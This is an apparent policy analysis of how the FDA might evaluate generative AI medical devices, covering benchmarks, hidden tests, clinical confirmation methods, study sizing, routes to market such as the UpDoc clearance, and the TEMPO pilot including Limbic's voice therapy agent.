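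The second problem is saturation. Once most products score near the maximum, the test no longer distinguishes between them. On a test of 500 questions, chance alone could explain the difference between 97% and 98%. Some of the remaining errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. If the key is outdated, a device that follows newer guidelines would lose points for correct answers.

The third problem is unrepresentative cases. In the Oxford trial, high exam scores didn't carry over to conversations with real users. Even a test made up entirely of realistic cases can misjudge a device because of the answer format it requires. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that the measured rate of triage failure changed when models answered in free text instead of single letters.

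Simulated patients could make testing cheaper and more varied. According to Wilson Sonsini, the FDA mentions synthetic data, simulations and virtual patient avatars, and asks how makers should account for differences from real data. Simulated patients are probably most useful for finding failures, because a maker can have them hide a symptom, change their story or beg for reassurance thousands of times without endangering anyone. They are much less suitable for estimating how often a device fails, because those in the Oxford trial were a poor guide to the real participants.

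### Hidden tests and independent testers

Benchmarks, as the FDA uses the term, are published and reusable, which makes contamination more likely. The agency asks whether qualified third parties could keep some datasets hidden from device makers and model developers. Third parties might also run parts of the assessment, provide expert adjudicators, or develop testing tools and standards.

Wilson Sonsini notes that the FDA cites two existing programs as possible analogues. In one, accredited laboratories test devices against FDA-recognized standards. In the other, the FDA qualifies a tool for a stated purpose, and any device maker can then use it for that purpose without justifying the tool again. Neither program currently covers the competency of generative AI.

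Even if the test questions are hidden, a maker that can submit its device, see the score, adjust the prompt and submit again will eventually fit the device to the test. Badano warned in 2024 that benchmarking risks this kind of overfitting. The tester could limit the number of attempts, report only a pass or fail, or replace some of the questions each year. But a maker that learns only that it failed won't know which danger to fix, so the tester might offer a separate practice set with full results.

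Innolitics likes the idea of a common exam because reviewers could compare scores across submissions. It compares this to the public leaderboards that rank general AI models by skill. The FDA would also consider tests that makers design for their own devices. A common test of hostile prompts could work for many products, but reviewers would learn nothing about a device for skin rashes from a question about stroke drugs. It would be sensible to use shared tests for general safety behavior and narrower tests for clinical tasks, with an outside expert checking any that a maker writes for its own device.

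Vaidya reports that provider groups want manufacturers to bear the burden of evaluation. Manufacturers know the most about how their devices work, but they also have the most to gain from a good result. A manufacturer could run and pay for the tests while another organization holds the hidden test cases and grades the answers. The cost would be harder on small companies, and the few organizations able to do this work might depend on manufacturers' fees.

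The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) wants the FDA to develop evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies. Device makers and clinicians can supply practical knowledge that the FDA lacks. But companies that help write a shared test may learn its contents or steer it toward what their products already do well. They could help define what the test measures without seeing its hidden test cases.

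### The dispute over "competency"

In Question 7, the FDA asks whether the competency-based approach is the right one. The Chamber supports rigorous testing but objects to the word "competency" because it implies general ability. It would instead test specific tasks, such as gathering information, choosing suitable treatments, recognizing when to escalate and responding to new facts. It also wants the results to show where a system is unreliable and what uncertainties remain.

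Much of this is already in the FDA's proposal. The ten elements include information gathering and escalation, and the maker would test the finished device for its intended use. The Chamber and the FDA therefore disagree less about the tests than about what to call a good result. The name still matters because a patient who hears that a chatbot "passed a competency assessment" may assume it has a doctor's judgment. A report such as "tested for advice on chest pain in adults, unreliable during pregnancy" would be more useful than a certificate of competency.

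Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that the term has also worried some legal experts, who question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work and expect confusion among regulators. Proposals to license AI systems like doctors go much further than the tests described here. The FDA says it would adapt the comparison with doctors to device law.

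Lenz objects instead that benchmarking and clinical confirmation essentially describe verification and validation, which device makers already do. Verification checks that a device meets its specifications, and validation checks that it meets users' needs in its intended use. Lenz doubts that new terms will help makers who have to record their tests in an existing quality system, especially for products that combine generative and ordinary functions.

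She is largely right about the terms. Covington also finds no sign that the FDA intends a separate standard of evidence for generative devices, and sees familiar concepts behind the proposed methods. But some of the FDA's proposals are new. Ordinary verification doesn't require makers to test for emotional manipulation or excessive refusal, and makers don't usually need graders who are independent of a model supplier. The FDA could keep these additions but describe them in existing terms, so makers wouldn't have to learn new ones.

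Lenz's other point is harder to answer. A maker should derive its acceptance criteria from design inputs, the written requirements a device has to meet. The FDA discusses how to measure performance but not how to write such requirements for a device whose answers vary and whose parts may keep changing. Lenz says this question should arguably come before the discussion of risk and testing.

The ten elements can serve as a checklist for writing requirements, but they contain no pass/fail thresholds. "Recognizes emergencies", for example, is too vague to test. "Recommends emergency care in at least 99% of heart attack cases, and in no more than 10% of cases that need only a routine visit" can be tested, even if the device words its answer differently every time. Someone has to choose those percentages by weighing missed heart attacks against needless trips to hospital. If the FDA leaves the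 choice to each maker, two chest-pain assistants could both pass their own tests while one misses five times as many heart attacks as the other.

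## Confirming performance in clinical conditions

A device that passes its benchmarks may still do badly with real patients and busy staff. The FDA is therefore considering a second step, clinical confirmation, in which the maker checks that the device performs as intended under real or clinically representative conditions. Innolitics lists the discussion paper's five approaches in rising order of rigor and patient exposure: retrospective evaluation, shadow deployment, standardized patient interactions, clinician adjudication and prospective studies. The FDA writes that confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case" and asks how makers should choose and justify an approach. Lenz considers the methods reasonable and says they have precedent with other types of device.

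### Retrospective evaluation

In a retrospective evaluation, the maker runs the device on inputs that real patients or clinicians produced earlier. The FDA would let makers supplement these with synthetic cases where real data are scarce. The test endangers nobody, and hospitals often know how each case ended. For example, a hospital could collect messages from 300 people who turned out to be having heart attacks, and the maker could find out within a day how many the chest-pain assistant would have sent to an emergency department.

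The main weakness is that someone else conducted the original conversation. If the assistant would have asked about jaw pain but the nurse didn't, the record has no answer, and the maker can't tell what the assistant would have advised next. Records can also omit the worst outcomes, since a patient who stayed home and died may never have contacted the hospital again.

Retrospective evaluation is therefore most convincing for a device that takes a fixed input and produces one output, such as a tool that drafts a summary from a radiologist's written findings. Such an evaluation might be enough on its own if a professional checks each draft and a mistake would do little harm.

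### Shadow deployment

Arnold & Porter describes shadow deployment as running the device in a live workflow without letting it affect patient care. The software records its outputs, but the people providing care don't see them. This can reveal problems that testing on old data would miss, such as incomplete hospital records or a change in the patient population since the maker collected its test cases.

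This works well for software that reads a scan, because the scan is the same whether or not anybody sees the result. It works poorly for a chat because, if patients can't see the assistant's messages, a nurse has to conduct the conversation. The assistant can only draft what it would have written at each turn, so it never gets answers to its own questions. The maker also doesn't learn whether patients would have understood or followed the advice.

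Hiding the assistant's outputs also raises an ethical problem, because the assistant might flag a heart attack that the nurse has mistaken for indigestion. The study team should decide in advance who will see such a warning and how quickly. If someone acts on it, the deployment is no longer purely a shadow, but that seems a minor drawback when a patient's life is at risk.

### Standardized patients

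Standardized patients are actors trained to portray a case consistently, as in medical school exams. The device can ask them its own questions, and researchers can give the same case to doctors for comparison. Researchers can also stage as many emergencies as they like.

Google researchers used this design to test AMIE, a conversational system that takes a patient's history and suggests diagnoses. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), actors presented 159 scenarios by text chat to AMIE and to 20 primary care doctors. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialists who reviewed the consultations rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

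The comparison favored AMIE in one respect, because AMIE normally works by text chat and the doctors do not. Actors also know their script, while many participants in the Oxford trial left important details out of their first message to the chatbot. A device could therefore do better with actors than with frightened patients. Tests with actors are a good way to find out whether the chest-pain assistant asks the right questions, but they would not be enough to justify selling it.

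### Clinician adjudication

In clinician adjudication, qualified clinicians judge the device's output on real cases, with or without knowing where the output came from. This is a way of scoring that a maker can combine with any of the other four approaches, though the FDA lists it separately.

A review's value depends on the reviewers, who may disagree about the right answer, as happened with the asthma cases in the ChatGPT Health test. A maker should use at least two reviewers per case and decide beforehand how to settle disagreements. Hiding the source of an answer reduces bias for or against AI, although the writing style may reveal it. Even when reviewers judge the advice sound, a patient may misread it.

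Adjudication might be enough for a tool whose users are qualified to reject its output. Reviewers and users would then be doing much the same job, although reviewers would have more time.

### Prospective studies

In a prospective study, researchers set the plan first and then follow patients while people use the device. Some of these studies have no comparison group. In others, researchers randomly assign patients or clinicians to work with or without the device. If the device poses a serious risk, the maker generally needs the FDA's permission before the study begins.

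AMIE has also been tested in a small study of this kind, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur et al., 2026), in which 100 adults chatted with it before an urgent care appointment at an academic medical center. Human supervisors watched every chat and never had to stop one. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Blinded reviewers rated its plans about as safe as the doctors' but less practical. The results support a larger study, but with only 100 chats, the true rate of chats that need to be stopped could still be almost 3%.

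A much larger study took place in Nairobi, where the clinic network Penda Health worked with OpenAI on AI Consult. The tool checks clinicians' notes and decisions during a visit and alerts them to possible errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. In a sample of visits rated by independent physicians, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

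This is some of the best evidence that a generative tool can improve ordinary care, though OpenAI supplied the model and helped run the study. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in patients' own reports of recovery. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, so a study needs many patients to detect an effect on recovery. The researchers also write that the benefit depended on active efforts to get clinicians to use the tool. A hospital that switched on the same software without those efforts might see less benefit.

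*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI-Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt et al., 2025) studied a model that drafts X-ray reports at a US academic health system. Across 23,960 radiographs, half of them reported with the model, documentation took an average of 160 seconds with the model and 189 without it. Peer review of 800 reports found no significant difference in clinical accuracy.

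That does not prove that accuracy stayed the same. If the sample had 400 reports from each group and 3% in each contained an error, the study could not rule out a difference of about two percentage points. The same model also screened 97,651 studies for unexpected cases of collapsed lung. It caught 72.7% of them, with very few false alarms. A test of reporting speed alone would not have revealed the cases it missed.

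### What to compare the device with

Many questions from patients and clinicians have several acceptable answers. For these, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians "whose consensus reflects the applicable standard of care", or with "a median clinician in practice". The question would then be whether the device does "as well as, or better than, a reference clinician" on the same task (quoted in DHInsights). Wilson Sonsini lists two other comparisons from the paper: a clinical reference standard, and the care that patients would probably get without the device. The table applies all four to the chest-pain assistant.

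| Comparator | How the maker could use it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reference standard | Check hospital tests to see who was having a heart attack | Good advice can look wrong afterwards |
| Expert panel | Ask several emergency doctors what each patient should have been told | Experts disagree, and few patients ever get a panel's opinion |
| Median clinician | Give the same conversations to a sample of ordinary doctors or nurses | The result depends on whom the maker recruits |
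| Care without the device | Compare with a nurse line, a search engine or waiting until morning | The alternative differs between places and changes over time |

Hospital tests are the best standard for judging whether a device missed an emergency, because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the chat. But many trips to the hospital prove needless only afterwards, so tests are a poor standard for judging whether the device was wrong to send the patient. A panel that sees only what the patient wrote would be fairer.

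The FDA recognizes that the median clinician could be a generalist or a specialist. An assistant that matched the median family doctor might fall well short of the median cardiologist. Even a device that fairly matches clinicians' average performance can pose different risks. If a doctor tends to miss heart attacks in young women, the risk is limited to one practice's patients, but a device with the same tendency endangers young women wherever it is sold. The maker should therefore compare the kinds of error as well as their number.

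The FDA's examples of the fourth comparator, which the Oxford trial used, are unaided clinical judgment, delayed specialist review and no intervention. The choice of comparator can decide the result, because a device that is mediocre compared with a specialist may still be far better than a six-month wait for one. That is a fair reason to authorize it where people do wait six months, but the maker shouldn't then sell it as a replacement for specialists whom patients can see next week.

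### The AI alone or the people using it

The FDA also notes that some intended uses may call for measuring the performance of the clinician and the device together. Together they can perform better or worse than the device alone. At the radiology practice whose results the FDA's advisers heard in 2024, radiologists' editing removed most of the drafting tool's significant errors. In the randomized trial by Wu and colleagues, physicians with access to a model did worse than the model alone.

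A maker that tested only the AI would have underrated the first tool and overrated the second. It should test the clinician and device together if a clinician will use the device, and the device alone if no one will check its output. The FDA calls this combination a "human-AI team", and the paper describes the human as a clinician. For the chest-pain assistant, though, the human is the patient. If the assistant gives the right advice in 99% of emergencies but only 80% of those patients follow it, about 79% get to hospital on its advice. Only a study with real patients can measure how many follow the advice.

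This matters for the choice of endpoint, the result a study is designed to measure. "The assistant advised emergency care" is easy to record. "The patient arrived at an emergency department within two hours" is closer to the device's purpose, though it also depends on things the maker can't control, such as whether the patient has a car or fears the bill. Reporting both would be sensible, because a large gap between them would be a reason to work on how the assistant communicates.

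### How many emergencies a study needs

The FDA concedes that these designs "may not be powered around traditional effectiveness endpoints", meaning they may be too small to show a benefit to patients. It asks in Question 12 how makers should set sample sizes. Lenz expects this to be the hard part, as it is with other devices.

A live study, like a benchmark, needs about 300 emergencies without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the chest-pain assistant misses fewer than 1%. If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the chance of handling *n* emergencies without a miss would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 299. If the plan allows one miss, the study needs 473 emergencies, the smallest *n* for which the chance of at most one miss, 0.99ⁿ + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, is below 5%.

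In shadow deployment, the maker has to wait for emergencies to occur. If 2% of chats are emergencies, collecting 299 of them requires about 15,000 chats. The last two columns of the table give the chance that the assistant passes if its true miss rate is 0.5% or 0.1%.

| Misses allowed | Emergencies needed | Chats needed | Passes if it misses 0.5% | Passes if it misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
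| 0 | 299 | 14,950 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 23,650 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 31,400 | 39% | 97% |

An assistant that misses only 1 emergency in 200 meets the target but would fail the smallest study almost four times out of five. A larger study makes this failure less likely, but the maker has to choose the size in advance. If the maker plans for 299 emergencies but extends the study to 473 after seeing one miss, an assistant that misses exactly 1% has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

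Someone also has to find out which of the 15,000 chats were emergencies. Checking only the patients whom the assistant would have sent to hospital would reveal none of the emergencies it missed. With the 99% sensitivity and 80% specificity used earlier, there would be about 11,700 patients whom it would not have sent, including three with emergencies. A random check of one in ten of these patients would have a 73% chance of finding none of the three. The maker would need to follow up nearly everyone, by telephone or through hospital records.

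Innolitics would size the study the way manufacturers now size studies of sensitivity and specificity. It would again use a language model as the judge, which would make it practical to review every chat. But the text of a chat wouldn't show that a patient collapsed the next morning, so the study would still need patient follow-up.

To make the same claim about a subgroup of patients, the maker would need many more chats. If 5% of emergencies involve patients who write in limited English, it would need almost 6,000 emergencies, or about 299,000 chats. It would be more practical to collect emergencies involving these patients from several hospitals' past records, and to accept a looser limit for this group in the live study.

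Retrospective evaluation and testing with actors cost less because every case can be an emergency, so the maker needs 299 different cases instead of 15,000 chats. These methods are less realistic than a live study, which is a good reason to combine the approaches. The maker could establish the miss rate mainly from records, test the questioning with actors, and use a smaller live study to look for failures that neither would reveal.

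A randomized trial is a poor way to compare rates of missed emergencies, because misses are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of emergencies missed from 2% to 1%, a trial would need about 2,300 emergencies in each group, or about 230,000 chats in all. A trial is much better for measuring needless hospital trips, which are common. About 13,000 patients would be enough to detect a rise in hospital visits from 20% to 22%. Randomization also gives the maker the comparison group it needs to tell how many trips the assistant added.

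### When a trial is needed

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes the most specific request on this subject, asking the FDA for examples of when shadow-mode evaluation is reliable enough to support review as evidence of performance, risk and fit with the clinical workflow. Device makers have good reason to want these examples, because shadow deployment costs less than a trial and exposes no patient to the device's advice. They also can't yet tell from the risk grid where a trial becomes necessary.

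The Chamber asks too much of shadow deployment in one respect. The method can show whether software fits the workflow technically, such as whether a draft report is ready before the radiologist opens the scan. It can't show whether the radiologist would read the draft carefully, ignore it or trust it too much, because the radiologist never sees it. The Chamber also wants makers to measure how a chat device responds to new facts, but shadow deployment tests this poorly because patients never receive the device's questions.

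Doctors' and providers' groups have different concerns. The AMA, the largest association of US physicians, calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Vaidya reports that providers would leave evaluation to device makers. But a maker can't run a shadow deployment or a trial without a hospital's patients, records and staff. Even if the maker pays, hospitals would have to do part of the work, and small ones may be unable to. If so, results would come mostly from large academic centers. Independent adjudicators could do some of the hospitals' work.

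Shadow deployment could be enough for a tool if its input doesn't depend on its own earlier outputs and a professional with time to disagree checks each result. Software that drafts routine radiology summaries may qualify. A prospective study is hard to avoid if the benefit depends on what people do with the output and a mistake could kill. The chest-pain assistant meets both conditions. Its first live study could copy the AMIE study's safeguard, with a nurse watching every chat and able to step in. The maker would count each intervention as a failure of the assistant, even if the patient wasn't harmed.

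## Choosing a route to market

Once the maker of the chest-pain assistant has its test results, it has to decide which kind of application to submit. It would probably prefer a 510(k) to a De Novo request, because a 510(k) often needs no clinical study and the FDA's standard fee for a De Novo request is almost seven times as high. But a 510(k) is open only to devices sufficiently like one already on sale.

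### Why breadth makes a 510(k) difficult

The FDA first compares a device's intended use with its predicate's, then asks whether any new technology raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. It considers test results only if the device passes both steps, so excellent results can't make up for failing either one.

Suppose the assistant's maker proposes a comparison with software that looks for signs of a heart attack in an electrocardiogram. Both products concern the same disease, but the software interprets a heart signal for clinicians, while the assistant advises patients based on what they write. The comparison fails because the intended uses differ. A questionnaire that sorts patients by urgency would be a closer match, if the FDA had cleared one. But a questionnaire has a limited number of paths, and its maker can test them all. The assistant raises the further question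 of what happens when a patient writes something nobody expected.

Each subject a product covers adds to the difficulty. If the hospital wanted the same chat function to advise on rashes and missed pills, the maker would need a predicate for each use. FDA guidance from 2014 also doesn't allow a maker to take the intended use from one predicate and the technology from another, so the maker couldn't combine a cleared questionnaire with a cleared chatbot for some other disease to form a predicate for the assistant.

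### What a De Novo offers

If there is no predicate, the maker can ask for a De Novo classification. The special controls for the assistant might include a maximum rate of missed emergencies, tests of long conversations and a warning that the device is not for children. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) reports that the FDA has made monitoring after sale a special control in a few recent De Novo decisions, and predicts that the agency will do so routinely for generative devices.

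The first maker has to find out what evidence will satisfy the FDA, while a competitor that later files a 510(k) can read the published special controls and know in advance what it has to meet. This gives companies a reason to wait for someone else to go first. But the first maker gets a head start in the market and some influence over the rules, since the FDA writes the controls around its device.

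The FDA also has to decide how broadly to define the new device type. A narrow definition, such as "software that advises adults with chest pain", would leave the maker of a similar tool for headaches with no predicate. A broad one, such as "software that advises patients on urgency", would cover the headache tool but might also cover a tool for newborns with fever, which needs quite different tests. Special controls can require evidence for each patient group and each condition, so a broad definition with demanding controls seems the better choice.

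PMA is the remaining route if special controls can't manage the risk. It suits a function such as starting a clot-dissolving drug without a doctor, but later manufacturers can't use a PMA-approved device as a predicate. The assistant doesn't need PMA just because it could cause a death. Software that recommends insulin doses could also cause one, and the FDA regulates it in class II.

### UpDoc's fixed core

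One such insulin product is UpDoc, which adults with type 2 diabetes use by prescription to adjust their insulin between visits. The FDA received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the device 85 days later. A clinician first sets the type of insulin, starting and maximum doses, blood sugar target and rules for changing the dose in a web portal. The patient then reports blood sugar readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, and receives instructions.

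FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* divides the cloud software into two parts. The Conversation Service, also called the UpDoc Agent, talks with the patient, and the Clinical Service computes the insulin instructions according to the clinician's settings. UpDoc states in its own summary, which FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, that the instructions depend solely on the protocol the prescribing clinician defined.

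The predicate was d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator from a company called Hygieia. The table compares the two.

| Feature | d-Nav | UpDoc |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Works out the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes, within a prescription | The same |
| How patients enter data | Keypad or linked glucose meter | Keypad, speech, chat or linked device |
| Symptoms | Not part of the calculation | A symptom in the protocol can change the dose or lock the system; any other symptom locks it, and the patient is told to seek medical attention |
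| Limit on each dose change | Generally 20%, with an exception for some increases | Set by the clinician, with a default of 20% |
| Dose increases | At most weekly | Every 3 to 10 days, as the clinician decides |

A patient might tell the app, "It was one fifty this morning, and I took my twelve units." The Conversation Service has to turn this into a fasting reading of 150 and a dose of 12. If the clinician's rule is to add two units when the average reading is above 130, the Clinical Service computes a new dose of 14 and the Conversation Service passes it on to the patient, so the language model never chooses the dose.

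That removes the danger of an invented dose as long as the conversation software repeats the computed figure accurately. But the model could mistake "one fifty" for "one fifteen", and the Clinical Service would then apply its rules correctly to the wrong reading. The model could also fail to record that the patient felt shaky, so the symptom lock would never engage. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) similarly says that the main question about the model is whether it extracts the right facts and sends them to the right place.

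UpDoc did no clinical testing for the application. It submitted software and cybersecurity tests, together with studies in which patients and clinicians tried the device's critical tasks. The FDA held the software documentation to the standard for a "major level of concern" because a wrong insulin recommendation can harm patients. Neither public document gives an error rate for readings that patients speak or type into the chat, where a language model would introduce a new risk.

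Innolitics traces the product to an earlier randomized trial at Stanford of a voice-based AI system for managing basal insulin. That trial ended in December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, one of the models UpDoc later reported using, so its results can't show how accurately the newer models record what patients tell them.

UpDoc fits the 510(k) route because it has a narrow purpose, an obvious predicate and a fixed calculation at its center. Its clearance includes a plan for later changes, which requires the dosing logic to remain deterministic, so that the same data always produce the same dose. A version in which the language model chose the dose would fall outside that plan and very probably need a new application.

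Other makers can now cite UpDoc as a predicate, but the FDA reviewed it under an old regulation for calculators that work from empirical equations. Innolitics notes that this regulation has no detailed list of special controls, so later devices would inherit no written requirements for language models. Small changes over a series of 510(k)s could also produce a device very different from UpDoc. One maker might add chat to a calculator, the next might let the chat interpret symptoms, and a third might let it suggest changes to the protocol. FDA reviewers would have to notice which change first raised different questions of safety. Letting the chat interpret symptoms seems the most likely one, because UpDoc only records whether a symptom is present.

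Innolitics expects the UpDoc approach to work for other dose calculators, for reminders and for tools that adjust treatment by a set protocol. It thinks the approach fits poorly with open-ended diagnosis, choosing a therapy or triage without fixed escalation criteria. The chest-pain assistant, as described so far, does this kind of triage. Its maker could instead have the model collect the facts and let fixed rules decide who needs an ambulance, which would be easier to test. But the rules would have to cover every important way patients describe a heart attack, and the maker would still need a predicate that advises patients on urgency.

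### Has the FDA authorized a generative device?

On 25 June 2026, UpDoc announced what it called the first FDA-cleared software device with patient-facing large language models. In September, the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized no generative AI device, which seems to conflict with UpDoc's announcement.

The company and the department were most likely counting different things. Neither of the FDA's public documents on UpDoc contains the terms "large language model" or "generative AI". In those documents, the cleared device is a dose calculator that patients can talk to. UpDoc may fall outside the FDA's 2024 definition of a generative device because its medical output comes from the clinician's protocol. The company can still truthfully advertise its language models if they run the conversation.

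Alternatively, the announcement may have concerned a different version from the one cleared in December 2025. Innolitics raised this possibility in June, when it couldn't tell whether the FDA had cleared a second application that was not yet public. But McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* connects the announcement to the December letter, and by September Innolitics also described the December device as having a voice agent in a limited role. UpDoc had told reporters in January 2024 that it used several language models, so it would be odd if the cleared version had none. However, the FDA's record doesn't identify any model, and the documents alone can't show whether the two versions were the same.

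The department's statement is therefore consistent with some authorized devices containing a language model. It is better evidence that, as of September 2026, the FDA had not authorized a device in which a generative model produces the diagnosis, treatment or medical advice. The agency has the least experience with that kind of device, and other makers can learn little from UpDoc's clearance about what evidence they would need to get one authorized.

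### What a breakthrough designation means

A few generative devices of that kind have breakthrough designations. To get one, a maker must show a reasonable expectation, though not yet proof, that its device can treat or diagnose a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition more effectively. The device must also meet at least one other criterion, such as using a breakthrough technology or having no approved alternative.

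After a device receives breakthrough designation, its maker has closer contact with FDA reviewers, which can include discussions about study design. But the designation doesn't determine the device's route to market or establish that the device works, and the maker may still fail to get the authorization it needs to sell it. A hospital that sees "breakthrough" in an advertisement can infer that the FDA considers the device promising enough for extra attention.

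The chest X-ray tools from Aidoc and the Radiology Partners subsidiary show why that attention might be useful. Existing radiology AI products typically look for particular findings, such as a collapsed lung, and the maker of a similar product can compare its results with theirs. A tool that drafts the whole report must handle anything visible on the image, including findings that have no predicate. Its draft can also be wrong by leaving something out. Before running an expensive study, the makers would want to know whether the FDA expects separate results for each finding or one judgment of the whole report.

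The FDA has also given the designation to a tool from Modella AI that analyzes pathology images together with clinical data. This tool raises a similar problem, since it could read the image correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion if it misinterprets the patient's history. Aidoc's chief executive, Elad Walach, told MedTech Dive that guidance specific to generative AI would be helpful but not critical. Companies with direct access to reviewers may need public guidance less than other companies do.

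### The TEMPO pilot

Through the Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot, some makers can already offer patients devices that FDA has not authorized. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* links the pilot to ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that rewards providers for improving the health of people with chronic conditions. The exemption from authorization applies only while a maker supplies the device within ACCESS, so the maker still needs authorization to sell it elsewhere for the same purpose.

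According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*, a manufacturer must be based in the United States to take part, and clinicians must supervise the care. The device must not present a potential for serious risk, and it must be for one of four areas: early risk factors such as high blood pressure or prediabetes; established diabetes, kidney disease or cardiovascular disease; chronic musculoskeletal pain; and depression or anxiety. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each area. The chest-pain assistant could not take part, because it deals with emergencies and a mistake could be fatal.

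Before choosing a manufacturer for the pilot, the FDA may ask for evidence that the device is adequately safe and has a reasonable chance of helping patients. It may also ask for a plan to limit risks, goals for patient outcomes, a statistical plan and a schedule of interim reports, for example every six months. The manufacturer should eventually file for authorization using the data it collects during the pilot.

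A manufacturer can also ask the FDA not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review. This could seriously weaken protections for patients who are helping to test a device. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* lists enhanced patient consent among the pilot's terms, which may make up for some of that loss. Patients should at least learn that the FDA has not authorized the device and that the company is collecting evidence about it.

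The FDA announced Dexcom as the first participant on 22 July 2026, and there were four by late August.

| Maker and product | Condition | What the product does |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom, Glucose Health Program | Prediabetes and type 2 diabetes | Gives tailored guidance based on a glucose sensor and helps screen for both conditions |
| Cadence, HypertensionOS | High blood pressure | Supports changes in medication |
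| Limbic, Unpacked | Depression or anxiety | Provides cognitive behavioral therapy by telephone through a voice agent |
| SonderMind, Adjunctive Care Application | Depression and anxiety | Supplements therapy or medication through a smartphone app |

*4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that the Cadence and Limbic products use generative AI. Innolitics adds that Dexcom's program includes generative insights. Dexcom's participation shows that a product's purpose can change its legal position. In the company's view, its earlier wellness feature needed no submission, but a program that helps screen people for diabetes has a medical purpose, even if some of the advice is the same.

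### Limbic's voice therapist

Limbic's product is the most ambitious of the four, because the AI conducts the therapy. Patients talk to the voice agent in scheduled 20-minute calls and need only a landline. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, clinicians review each patient's progress and session content, receive safety alerts in real time, and can take over. The company gave the FDA more than 100 pages of documentation, including nine peer-reviewed studies.

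Innolitics describes the most informative of these studies, a randomized comparison published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. The 227 participants had concerns such as low mood or worry but reported no risk of harming themselves. Each had one live session with a human therapist, a general language model or the same model inside Limbic's software, which screens messages, constrains the prompt and checks each reply. Twenty-two clinicians then rated transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted the session.

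Sessions with Limbic's software averaged 4.5 on a standard scale of therapists' skill, compared with 3.2 for the language models alone, and also scored higher than the human therapists' sessions. This is good evidence that the added software improved how the sessions were conducted. It doesn't show that patients recovered, because the participants were volunteers who had one session each, and the clinicians rated transcripts rather than changes in symptoms.

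More worryingly, in one of the study's smaller tests, Limbic's detector for messages that suggest suicide or abuse scored 0.69 on F1, which combines the share of risky messages caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The F1 score alone is a poor basis for judging safety. The detector could reach 0.69 by catching 90% of risky messages with only 56% of its alarms correct, which would annoy the supervising clinicians. It could also reach 0.69 with 90% of its alarms correct but only 56% of risky messages caught, which would miss almost half of the dangerous messages.

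The pilot excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, and people over 80 with signs of frailty. These exclusions make it more plausible that the requirement of "no serious risk" is met. But someone can develop suicidal thoughts after starting treatment, and FDA advisers worried in 2025 that even a prescribed therapy device might miss signs of self-harm. Patient safety therefore depends heavily on how quickly Limbic's clinicians respond to alerts, and on whether they also read sessions that triggered no alerts.

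### What the pilot can prove

TEMPO is a temporary exemption for collecting evidence, and patients and doctors should not treat selection as a weaker form of approval. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated the effectiveness of the selected devices for their uses in the pilot. Innolitics therefore overstates the FDA's decision when it argues that, by admitting Limbic, the agency has agreed that there is enough clinical evidence to put the product on the market.

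The evidence may also be hard to interpret. People often seek treatment for depression when they feel at their worst, and many would feel somewhat better three months later whatever they did. If half of Limbic's patients improve substantially, the device's benefit could be large or almost zero, depending on how many would have improved without it. The FDA asks for performance goals and a statistical plan, but its list of requested information doesn't include a comparison group. Makers could compare their patients with similar Medicare patients in ordinary care, or offer the device to some practices a few months later than others.

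If Medicare pays for improvement, companies have a reason to enroll patients who are likely to improve and to put less effort into those who are not, which would make the device look better than it is. Outcome reports should therefore cover everyone who started, including patients who stopped responding.

Despite these weaknesses, the pilot may show how a generative device performs over months of use by older patients, which a study of single sessions with volunteers can't. It also gives the FDA a chance to see problems before it writes general rules. The pilot will be most useful if the agency publishes results for the devices that fail as well as for those it later authorizes.

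### Whether the routes need updating

AdvaMed has kept to the position that Al-Faruque reported in January 2025, that the FDA's existing tools are enough, whereas the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market. 24x7's *AdvaMed unveils AI policy roadmap to guide medtech regulation and innovation* describes AdvaMed's 2025 plan, which drew on advice from device makers such as Siemens and Philips and technology companies such as Microsoft and Google. In the plan, AdvaMed argued that the FDA's framework was already equipped for AI and that new oversight structures were unnecessary.

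In its February 2026 response to a government request for information about AI in healthcare, AdvaMed (2026) supported "upholding the FDA's existing risk-based regulatory paradigms while adapting when needed". It wanted the FDA to adapt through guidance, faster recognition of international standards and adequate resources. AdvaMed and the radiologists therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest, since new guidance could change what a maker has to prove while leaving the three routes in place.

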